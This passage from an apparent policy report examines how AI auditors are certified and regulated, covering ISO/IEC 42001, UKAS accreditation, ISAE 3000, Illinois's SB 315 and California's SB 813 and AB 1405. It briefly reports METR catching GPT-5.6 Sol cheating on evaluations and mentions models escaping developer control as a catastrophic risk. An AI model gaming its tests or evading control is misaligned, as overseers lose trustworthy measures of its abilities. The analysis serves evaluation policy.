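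ISO/IEC 42006 also covers access to information, which auditors in New York found hard to get. Before the audit, the client has to say which information it wants to withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do a proper audit without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. A client that objects could still look for a less demanding certifier.

The competence requirements are mostly about experience. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor must also have 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and must have done ten days of auditing or three audits of management systems of any kind in the past five years.

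The audit team must also collectively know about subjects such as machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment. The final draft of the standard leaves each certifier to define how deep that knowledge must go (ISO published the finished version in July 2025). One certifier might want an auditor who has trained models, while another might accept someone who has taken a short course. An accreditor can challenge a certifier that requires too little, but it has no common exam with which to compare certifiers.

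The leader of an audit team should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced auditor. When the standard was new, hardly anyone could have done this. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore lets team leaders count three audits of information security management instead, until the end of the second year after its year of publication, which is 2027. This is a practical way to get the first audits started, but some of the first team leaders may know much more about information security than about AI.

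ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditors such as UKAS to be impartial, use competent assessors and reassess the certifiers they approve, and it bars them from selling the services they accredit. Accreditors also check one another through peer evaluation, in which a team from other countries' accreditors examines an accreditor's files and observes its assessors at work. Those that pass can join agreements to recognise each other's accreditations, so a certifier doesn't have to repeat the whole process in every country.

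Peer evaluation can catch an accreditor that approves certifiers without watching them work. But nobody at any level of this chain has to test the medicines chatbot. The extra levels make it more likely that A and B both meet ISO/IEC 42001, but don't further help a buyer choose between their chatbots.

### From UKAS's pilot to the first certificates

UKAS had to learn how to approve these certifiers while they were still learning how to do the audits. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported in July 2024, when UKAS was setting up a pilot, that six certification bodies had applied. The number later reached eight, according to UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update*, and UKAS was still working out what its assessors needed to know.

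By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing UKAS's accreditation process for ISO/IEC 42001 and another 12 were going through it. UKAS had set up a committee of advisers, hired technical specialists and was observing audits in Britain, the US, China and India. BSI then became the first certifier to get the accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (November 2025). LRQA has since been accredited, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The pilot is over, and UKAS now handles applications as part of its ordinary work.

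In August 2026, UKAS also accredited PECB to certify individuals who audit or set up AI management systems. PECB (2026) says it was the first body to receive this accreditation from UKAS. Its certificates help fill the gap in accredited certification that the UK government had found a year earlier, but only for people who audit management systems, not for people who test models.

Some companies got certified without waiting for UKAS, because accreditors elsewhere had moved faster. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. AWS's auditors returned a year later and found no nonconformities. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the American body ANAB, issued it.

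Both companies were certified before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the special requirements for AI auditors, in July 2025. Drafts already existed, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 applied throughout. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says that the new standard sets specific criteria for auditors' competence because the market is new, and that certifiers now have to meet the standard to get accreditation.

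The scope of a certificate matters because a company can have one product certified and leave out another. One of Microsoft's certificates covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat, and another covers Security Copilot and the models in its Azure AI Foundry service. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 under “Our accreditations” and describes a management system that covers its consumer and business products and models.

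Companies sometimes describe these certificates in ways that could mislead a casual reader. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote of “independent validation” of a framework that includes rigorous testing to verify that its systems behave as intended. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that a company has a process for such tests and follows it, but doesn't have to repeat the tests. For example, an auditor could ask whether OpenAI has a procedure for responding when an evaluator catches a model cheating, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The auditor could not fail OpenAI for exceeding a limit on cheating, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set one.

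Certificates also last longer than most models. A certified company must report changes that could affect its management system. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners and major changes to processes, but not new products as such. The medicines company could replace its chatbot's underlying model twice between annual visits and keep its certificate. This makes sense if the company's process for checking new models works, which the auditors are supposed to have established.

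### Laboratories have to validate their methods

An organisation that tests AI models could seek a different kind of accreditation, under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditor grants it for particular tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water. If the laboratory has developed its own method or adapted someone else's, it must validate the method by providing evidence that it is fit for its purpose. For lead, it could add a known amount to clean water and check whether the method detects that amount. The laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, compare them with those of other laboratories.

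A good evaluator could probably meet these requirements for a simple benchmark like GSM8K. Validating a measurement of an agent's time horizon would be much harder, because nobody has a model with a known time horizon to check it against. An evaluator could vary the settings and see how much the result changes, as the UK did with its hacking puzzles, but a result that stays the same can still be wrong.

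The evaluator might then be tempted to define the test narrowly to make validation easy. It could apply for accreditation to measure “the time horizon on our tasks, counting cheating as failure”. An accreditor could reasonably approve this if the evaluator got consistent results. But a customer who read only “accredited to measure time horizons” would assume the figure was a sound measure of what the model can do.

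### What accreditation could not do for forensic science

Forensic science shows how this can go wrong. Many American crime laboratories were accredited and many examiners were certified, yet in 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences found little rigorous research to validate the basic premises of many forensic methods. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* lists bite mark, firearm and microscopic hair analysis among the fields that had not established their validity.

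Suppose an accredited laboratory receives photographs of a bite mark on a victim's arm. It labels and stores them correctly, and two certified examiners independently compare them with a suspect's teeth, following a written procedure. An accreditor could check every step and find no fault. But if skin doesn't preserve the shape of teeth well enough to identify a person, the comparison still can't show that the suspect made the mark.

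In 2015, President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more could be done to make forensic evidence reliable. PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers, and its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), concluded that forensic science needed clearer scientific standards for the validity of its methods, and evaluations of individual methods against those standards. One section is headed “Neither Experience nor Professional Practices Can Substitute for Foundational Validity”. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. Accreditation is a professional practice, so on this view it can't make up for missing studies.

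Researchers can do such studies without first agreeing on how examiners should reach their conclusions. They prepare pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different ones, so they know the right answers and can count the examiners' mistakes. This is similar to the proficiency test in which AI evaluators would look for cheating in transcripts that experts had already checked.

The report met strong resistance. On the day it came out, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies and that this discredited the report. The FBI also suggested that some relevant studies might be missing, but PCAST's reply, in an addendum, credited the FBI with recognising the need for such evidence and leading research on fingerprints. Forensic scientists who disliked the report also continued to study examiners' error rates.

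Many courts were slower to change. *Up to the Courts*, an article on forensic testimony, reports that in many cases scientists and judges still disagree about how to establish that such evidence is reliable. It recounts an exchange with a witness who claimed an error rate of zero because every defendant in the cases where he had testified had been convicted. The convictions did not show that his method was accurate, since the juries may have convicted partly because they believed him. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake if they treated satisfied clients or a renewed accreditation as proof that their tests work.

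The comparison with forensic science is not entirely fair to ISO/IEC 42001, because a management-system auditor doesn't claim that a model is safe, whereas forensic experts told juries that a mark came from a particular person. The standard's labelling rules even forbid the company to imply that its model is safe. The danger is that a regulator or an insurer accepts the certificate as evidence of safety anyway. The comparison applies more directly to laboratory accreditation, where the evaluator does report a finding about the model.

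AI evaluators would also have to repeat their validation more often than firearms examiners do. Gun barrels scratch bullets in much the same way from year to year, so a good validation study stays useful for a long time. A test that works on this year's AI agents may not work on next year's, because the new agents have seen the answers or found a new way to cheat.

### Why process rules can still help

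Still, process rules could help evaluators find better measures. If evaluators record exactly what they did, others can repeat the work, compare the results and find out why they differ. This is how the international institutes traced the error in Singapore's first GSM8K score. New York's audits were much harder to compare because the reports had no common format.

The UK government's worry that certifying a process implies a consensus that doesn't exist applies less to rules like these. An auditor can record which questions she asked, how she scored the answers and what she left out, without claiming that her test is the best one. If someone later finds a flaw in the test, the records show which results to recalculate.

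ISO/IEC 42001 can give companies that use it some of this benefit. After three years of proper records, the medicines company can see whether its latest chatbot is worse than the last one. If the chatbot harms a patient, the auditors should be able to trace the failure to a part of the management system, such as a risk assessment that ignored children's doses. They could then ask the company to correct it, which may prevent the next accident.

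Outsiders learn much less, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes nearly everything that auditors see confidential. Anyone may ask a certifier whether a company's certificate is valid and what it covers, but not what the company's tests found. A certifier that audited both A and B would know that B's chatbot had done far worse, but couldn't tell anyone without the companies' consent. Hundreds of companies could therefore improve their own tests without moving closer to a common one. Rules for evaluators who publish their methods, like the best-practice guide from the international network, seem more likely to lead to shared measures.

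A company can also follow careful procedures and still keep repeating a bad test. If company B's questions never mention drugs that interact with alcohol, it will miss the same dangerous answers every quarter, however well it documents the tests. An auditor with a background in medicines might notice the gap, but one who mainly knows information security probably wouldn't.

Certifiers could reduce the confusion by printing more on the certificate, such as the limit a company has set for itself, its latest result and how it ran the test. Buyers could then see that A's limit is a hundred times stricter than B's, without anyone having to agree on the right limit. They would still need to know whether the two companies had asked their chatbots equally difficult questions.

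## Illinois: compulsory audits under general auditing standards

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary, but Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. Auditors must follow “generally accepted auditing standards and best practices”, a phrase borrowed from accountancy, but the law doesn't specify which standards these are for AI.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in the law firm summary *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already impose safety duties on large AI developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill on AI auditing by the California Assembly Committee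 on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The yearly audit and who sees the report

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose model and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

From 2028 each of them must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's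 or user's control.

The framework must describe, for example, how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The Act itself does not set a threshold for danger. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

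The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties, and doesn't have to test any model. The report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has “substantially complied”
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power
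- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact that version too, so the state may never see the whole document.

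The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. These penalties apply only to developers, so the Act doesn't punish an auditor for bad work.

### Who may be an auditor

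In May 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, told a committee that he saw nothing in the bill to stop “my next-door neighbor” from being an auditor. According to CNHI's news report *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, lawmakers then added amendments to clarify who may do the audits.

Under the final text, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

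This wording suits large firms. An accountancy firm that has used a safety researcher as a contractor seems to meet the experience requirement. Two leading researchers who have just started a firm might not, because they have never hired anybody. The independence rule doesn't mention services other than auditing, so it is unclear whether a firm that earns millions from advising a developer has a "financial interest" in that developer.

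Nobody approves auditors in advance, and Illinois will have no register of them. From January 2027, the large developers being audited must file a statement with details such as their owners and contacts, and the state's emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have filed.

In practice, the developer decides first whether an auditor is competent. The Attorney General could later sue the developer for the penalty, arguing that a poor audit didn't satisfy the Act. A court might then have to decide what competence and "generally accepted" standards mean for AI, perhaps long after the public had read the audit.

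The Act doesn't give anyone the job of choosing the standards either. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that the agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This would be an easy way to make the first audits more alike, and auditors could depart from the guidance if they found something better. The Act's own timetable for improvement is slow, because the agency's first annual report, which can recommend changes to the law, isn't due until January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

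### What accountants' rules supply

ISAE 3000 is the obvious candidate for a generally accepted standard, and evaluators in Britain can already use it. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, published *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* in 2013. It covers assurance work on anything other than past financial information. According to BABL AI, the American accountants' equivalent is much the same in substance.

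An auditor doesn't have to be an accountant to use ISAE 3000, but must follow ethical and quality control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. The person in charge of the audit needs extensive training and practice in assurance, and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. She can bring in an expert on, say, biological weapons, but she must check that the expert is competent and objective, and she remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

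Before accepting the work, the auditor must also determine whether the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The table explains each one, based on definitions from ICAEW, and gives invented examples of promises in a developer's framework that lack it.

| Criteria must be | Meaning | A promise that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | They help readers of the report make decisions | “We test whether our model writes polite emails” |
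| Complete | They omit nothing that could affect the conclusion | “We test for help with biological weapons”, with no mention of cyberattacks |
| Reliable | Similarly qualified auditors would get reasonably consistent results | “We do not release models with excessive autonomy” |
| Neutral | They don't bias the conclusion | A danger threshold that the company raised after its model had crossed it |
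| Understandable | They lead to a clear conclusion | “We apply Tier 2 controls to Class C models”, with neither term explained |

Reliability causes the most trouble in AI. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below 100 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. A promise not to release any model with a time horizon above 100 hours would therefore be an unreliable criterion unless the developer also specified the scoring rule.

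If the criteria are unsuitable, the auditor must ask the client to change them. If the client won't, she can't accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires her to, and even then she can't claim to have followed ISAE 3000. This exception probably doesn't apply in Illinois, which requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't require any particular auditor to accept the work.

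An auditor who discovers the problem only after starting must consider withdrawing. If she continues, she must state a reservation, reach a negative conclusion or decline to conclude, depending on how serious the problem is.

ISAE 3000 requires readers to have access to the criteria the auditor applies, but the Illinois Act allows a developer to redact its published framework. If the developer redacts its danger threshold, readers will learn that it stayed within a limit but not what the limit was.

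ISAE 3000 also requires enough documentation for an experienced outsider to understand the auditor's main judgements. The Illinois Act lets a developer restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor from copying or keeping documents, and make her read them on its premises. These restrictions protect real secrets, but a developer that used all of them could make it hard for her to keep the records ISAE 3000 requires.

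### Brown's argument that only the criteria are missing

Shea Brown, BABL AI's founder, argues that people who want to professionalise AI evaluation are spending too much effort on problems that accountants have already solved. ISAE 3000 covers how independent an auditor must be, what evidence she needs and what her report should contain. He thinks AI lacks criteria for how systems should behave, such as how fair a hiring tool has to be.

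The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups, however, called the AI auditing ecosystem “virtually non-existent” in a letter opposing another bill on AI auditors. They complained that it lacked standard audit procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the letter, considered the lack of such a framework the main obstacle to compulsory audits in California.

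Brown's argument is a good reply to the complaint about conduct, since a legislature could require auditors to follow ISAE 3000. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about procedures, because the gaps he concedes make up a large part of the work. He accepts that assurance rules need more guidance for AI systems, whose answers vary between runs. For example, he says nobody has settled how many outputs an auditor needs to sample. He also thinks too few people combine auditing skills with the technical knowledge to evaluate AI.

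Accountancy bodies usually publish criteria that many companies share, and auditors can presume that those are suitable. Brown writes that auditors of AI mostly use criteria developed for the particular audit, and have to judge for themselves whether those criteria are good enough. An accountancy firm with no experience of AI is badly placed to make that judgment.

BABL AI conducts audits under ISAE 3000, so Brown has a commercial interest in persuading lawmakers to adopt it. But firms like his would lose some business if they applied the refusal rule strictly, because they would have to turn down clients with vague criteria.

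### Questions an auditor can and cannot answer

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give every model a test on biological weapons before release. If a model answers more than 60 percent of the questions correctly, the developer will add safeguards before releasing it. The developer releases four models in 2028, which score 41, 48, 57 and 66 percent.

An auditor can compare the test dates with the release dates. She finds that the company tested the first three models in time but tested the fourth two days after its release, and only then added the safeguards. The company broke its promise, and any competent auditor with the same records should reach the same finding.

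It is harder to say whether the company "substantially complied", because the Act doesn't define the phrase. ISAE 3000 helps a little, since it treats an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's readers. The late test was on the only model that crossed the threshold, and people used that model for two days without safeguards. Most auditors would presumably call the late test material. They might disagree if it had been on the model that scored 41 percent.

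Suppose that testers try to get around the new safeguards and obtain dangerous instructions in 3 of 1,000 attempts. The auditor can confirm that the company recorded the figure correctly, but she has no basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because neither the Act nor the framework sets a limit. One auditor might accept the risk because the instructions alone don't make a weapon, while another might reject it because a patient attacker can try thousands of times.

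If the company had promised in its framework to keep the rate at or below 1 in 1,000, the auditor could say that it had broken that promise, but she still couldn't say that 1 in 1,000 was safe enough.

Auditors can settle most of the questions the Act gives them by checking the company's records. But the audit also covers the Act's ban on misleading statements, which could force an auditor to judge how risky a model is. If the company announces that its new model poses "minimal risk" of helping terrorists, the auditor has to decide whether this is materially false or misleading. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. To judge whether the claim was reasonable, the auditor would have to interpret the test results, and two auditors could interpret them very differently.

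### When the audited company writes the framework

The developer in this example is easy to audit because it promised a specific test and threshold. It could instead have promised to "consider additional safeguards where appropriate". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several AI companies already publish frameworks with similar promises that no auditor can meaningfully check, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

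The Act gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking its own. A company that promises safeguards at 60 percent breaks the law if it doesn't apply them, but a promise only to consider safeguards is hard to break. The fines are small for companies of this size. A published audit listing broken promises may worry them more, but it too mainly hurts companies that made clear promises.

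A company can also change its promises. If a model scores 66 percent, the company can raise its threshold to 70 and release the model without extra safeguards. The Act requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. An auditor who checks the release against the new threshold would find that the company complied.

This has some limits. The framework must address every topic on the Act's list, including how the company incorporates national and international standards, so it will probably become more specific as those standards appear. Journalists, researchers and competitors can also compare frameworks and ask why one company's threshold is lower than another's. The ban on misleading statements would apply if a company gave a false reason for a change.

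Auditors could also push developers to make clearer promises. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should decline to check a framework that two competent people would interpret differently. If all qualified auditors did so, developers would have to rewrite their frameworks or go without the audit that the law requires. But the Act doesn't mention ISAE 3000, and the developer chooses and pays its auditor. If one firm objects to wording such as "where appropriate", the developer can look for another that accepts it.

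The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. This would be the most direct solution, but lawmakers would have to supply the missing criteria. They could start modestly by requiring every framework to name its tests, give a threshold for each and state what the company will do if a model crosses it, while leaving each company to choose the thresholds. Auditors could then check every developer's promises, though some developers might promise very little.

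### How auditors handled broad duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has already applied accountants' rules to audits of algorithms. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including how their algorithms recommend and remove content. BABL AI reports that the European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. The Commission also required reasonable assurance, the stricter of the standard's two levels, and referred to international rules on how audit firms manage quality.

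Most of the duties concerned procedures. An auditor had to check, for instance, whether a platform had a process for managing risks, documented its systems and followed its own policies. The Big Four accountancy firms, which did some of the early audits, could do this part of the work.

The audit firms were much less equipped to judge what the algorithms did. Few criteria existed for this, so each firm worked from the text of the law and developed its own benchmarks for what was sufficient.

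Suppose a law of this kind requires a video platform to limit how often it recommends dangerous diets to teenagers. One firm might be satisfied if the platform had studied the problem and changed its algorithm. Another might set up test accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds and insist that at most 1 in 200 recommendations promote such diets. Both firms could follow ISAE 3000 and still reach opposite conclusions because they applied different benchmarks. A reader who saw only the conclusions might think the firms disagreed about the platform's behaviour.

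Brown regards the Digital Services Act as proof that ISAE 3000 works for algorithms, but his verdict needs some caution because he was part of the campaign to persuade the Commission to use the standard. His evidence does show that audit firms can organise this kind of work and write intelligible reports on it. It also shows that when criteria were missing, the firms wrote their own and went ahead, which they may well do in Illinois too.

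The Illinois audits should be somewhat easier, because the developer's framework supplies at least some of the criteria. Auditors will have less need to invent benchmarks when a company has made specific promises, but if it has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, they will face the same problem as the platforms' auditors.

### How far the comparison with accountants goes

Brown's best argument for starting now is that the audit profession has expanded into new subjects before, including environmental audits, cybersecurity and sustainability reports, all of which took time to develop. If those auditors had waited for complete criteria, they would have had less experience to draw on in writing them. On this view, a state could approve AI auditors for their independence, record-keeping and general auditing skill before the criteria are complete.

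But financial auditors can establish basic facts without an agreed standard, which AI evaluators often can't do. Two accountants who disagree about how to value a shop's unsold coats can still count the coats, check the invoices and ask the bank how much money the shop has. Even without a national standard, they could catch a shopkeeper who had invented half his stock. Much of the disagreement in AI evaluation is about the scores themselves, as with METR's, or about whether a test measures a dangerous ability at all. A licence based on general auditing skill would show that someone can check a developer's records, but it would be weak evidence that she can tell whether the tests in those records were any good.

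Financial auditors also usually compare a company's accounts with rules that outsiders wrote. Even an honest audit would be a weak check on a shopkeeper who could define "profit" himself and change the definition after a bad year. Illinois developers have roughly this freedom over their danger thresholds, although they must set and change them publicly.

The Illinois audits could still help auditors develop criteria, because each published report must describe its method. An auditor who finds a good way to test a developer's safeguards, or to decide what "substantially complied" means, will have to describe it publicly, so competitors can copy or criticise it. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have no such duty to publish. But if developers redact their auditors' methods as trade secrets, each audit firm will have to work out its criteria alone.

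## California and Congress: approving evaluators while measures are still being proposed

Illinois requires audits but doesn't approve the auditors. Two California laws passed on 9 September 2026 let the state approve or register evaluators, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, an evaluator applying for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) proposes its own measures in its application. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join an official register. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring IVOs to hold a federal licence.

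### From private regulators to a voluntary status

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. Lawmakers soon replaced its contents with a proposal for the Attorney General to designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. Under this version, each applicant would have needed a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and "malign persuasion" acceptably low. Once designated, it would have had to withdraw its certificate from any model that stopped meeting its requirements.

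In return, developers with a certificate would have received legal protection. If a certified AI system misread a sensor in a factory and a machine crushed a worker's hand, the first wording would have let the developer use the certificate as a defence against her claim. By July 2025 lawmakers had weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The worker could still have won, but only by producing evidence to overturn the presumption.

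The plan resembles regulatory markets, an idea that law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out in their 2023 paper of that name. The government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. For example, a government might decide that driverless taxis must injure no more people per million miles than careful human drivers do. One regulator might inspect the software, while another might test each taxi over thousands of simulated miles in fog.

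The government can check the taxi regulators' work by counting injuries, but checking a regulator of biological risks by its results would mean waiting for its clients' models to cause epidemics. So for the most serious risks, officials have to judge the methods directly, a job that a regulatory market was supposed to leave to the private regulators.

The non-profit Fathom sponsored SB 813, which in California means that it promoted the bill from outside the legislature. Fathom later welcomed the federal bill as a way to build “a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers”.

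Later versions of SB 813 dropped the legal protection. The version the Senate passed 31 to 7 in January 2026 gave a new state commission the job of designating evaluators. By June, the bill also gave the commission the job of writing standards for AI systems. The commission's seven members would have included people from a large and a small AI business, an academic, a workers' representative and the head of the state's accountancy board.

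The commission would have written two tiers of standards. An auditor would have used a minimum compliance standard to check whether a system met California's legal requirements. An advanced safety standard would have identified systems that far exceeded them. Outside experts could have submitted drafts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs as “super-auditors” who could apply the advanced tier.

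The enacted law has no commission and neither tier of standards. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's Department of Technology, will designate IVOs instead. It must consider existing standards but doesn't have to write the missing ones.

### What an IVO has to show

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs, but SB 813 sets no deadline for the first designation. The law's final text requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the “benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies” they propose to use. In setting its criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO assesses a system's risks, identifies the measures behind its assessment and has staff with enough technical expertise.

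An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO also should not depend on the developer for its operations or management. An evaluator that can run its tests only on computing power donated by the developer might fail this requirement, although the law doesn't specify how much help is allowed.

The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO or end its designation. It has to consider problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and failure to follow “appropriate standards”. Outdated methods aren't on the list, though the agency could treat them as a sign of incompetence.

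Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and describes relevant changes in its funding. The IVO may redact trade secrets, but must keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to report what its assessments found, so lawmakers will be able to compare the IVOs' methods but not how often each IVO finds a problem.

The law is most likely to produce a standard through its working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, and each has a reason to object if a rival pushes for a test that only the rival's model can pass. But all the companies would benefit from tests that are cheap and easy to pass, so the safety experts will need enough influence to resist pressure for such tests. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

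No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard the agency has identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A jury could hear that the system had passed an audit and still find its developer careless. The clause doesn't cover audits under other standards, so an IVO that invents a better test may not be able to offer its clients the same benefit.

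### How an agency could judge a method without a standard

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI agent to pay customers' bills, and two evaluators have applied to become IVOs. The first proposes to send the agent 2,000 written scam messages and count how often it pays. The second would hire 20 fraud investigators and give each a day to trick the agent by any means. On the same agent, the first records 10 payments, a rate of 0.5 percent, while 9 of the second's 20 investigators succeed.

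Both results could be correct, because the first measures how the agent handles ordinary scams and the second how it handles determined criminals. An official can check whether the 2,000 messages resemble real scams and whether the investigators know current tricks, but without a standard she has no clear basis for rejecting either method. If she approves both evaluators, the bank will probably hire the first and advertise its 0.5 percent result.

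SB 813 leaves open how closely the agency must examine an evaluator's methods. The agency could designate any qualified evaluator that describes its measures clearly, or it could require evidence that the measures work. SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor with “demonstrated expertise” in assessing risks, which seems to favour requiring evidence.

The agency could get such evidence by testing applicants on known faults. It could prepare ten copies of the payment agent, make six of them vulnerable to particular tricks, and ask each applicant to find the six. If the first evaluator found five and the second found three, the agency would learn something about both methods without first deciding which was right in principle. It could also see whether an applicant wrongly flagged any of the four sound copies.

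Officials can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of, so an evaluator could do well in such a trial and still miss a new kind of attack. Good trials would also be expensive, and the agency would have to build new ones as agents changed. But even a basic trial would reveal more about an evaluator than a list of qualifications, and the agency could publish the results so that working groups and customers could compare the methods.

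Even without trials, the agency could require an IVO to state what its test leaves out. The first evaluator would then have to add that nobody had tried to trick the agent in conversation. This wouldn't show which method was better, but it would make the 0.5 percent figure harder to misuse.

### A register that doesn't test competence

AB 1405 applies to more evaluators than SB 813 but requires less of them before they start work. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The law's final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems needed for an AI system to comply with state law, so an evaluator who only measures how well a model can hack would probably not need to register.

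To register, an auditor provides contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certificates it holds and a description of itself in up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, with references to the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. Registration requires no exam, minimum qualification or trial audit. A recent graduate who filled in the form and paid the fee could get a registration number, which auditors must display in their advertisements.

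The law has rules on competence, but they apply after registration, and nobody checks compliance in advance. The people who carry out an audit must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, and the auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards “to the extent appropriate standards are available”. The agency may investigate complaints, and can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

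It is unclear who would complain about a careless audit. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, which has no reason to object if the audit found nothing wrong. Outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own staff may be the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 protects employees who report misconduct. New York also relied on complaints, with little success.

The conduct rules are more specific. Auditors can't have a financial or business interest that would impair their independence, or audit a system they helped design. Former employees of a company can't audit work they had material responsibility for there until 12 months after they leave. People working on an audit can't seek a job with the company while the audit is under way. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law allows them to apply as soon as the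 audit ends.

Auditors must also describe the limits of each audit, including any gaps in their evidence or access. If a company refuses to show its training data, its auditor must report the refusal. A rule like this would have helped readers of New York's audits.

Accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting the rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants. The board already has investigators and a code of conduct, so this avoids some duplication.

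The exemption could cause trouble later, however. AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt further professional standards, including on competence, so it could one day require auditors to pass an exam on testing AI agents. Because the exemption covers these further standards too, an accountant who followed her profession's rules would apparently count as meeting the new requirement without taking the exam. Those rules require professional competence, but they weren't written with AI agents in mind.

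### Objections to starting before there are standards

Business groups opposed AB 1405 from early on. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because comprehensive standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist. The coalition expected audits to be costly and inconsistent, and to damage trust in AI and auditing. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it preferred impact assessments, which companies can usually carry out themselves.

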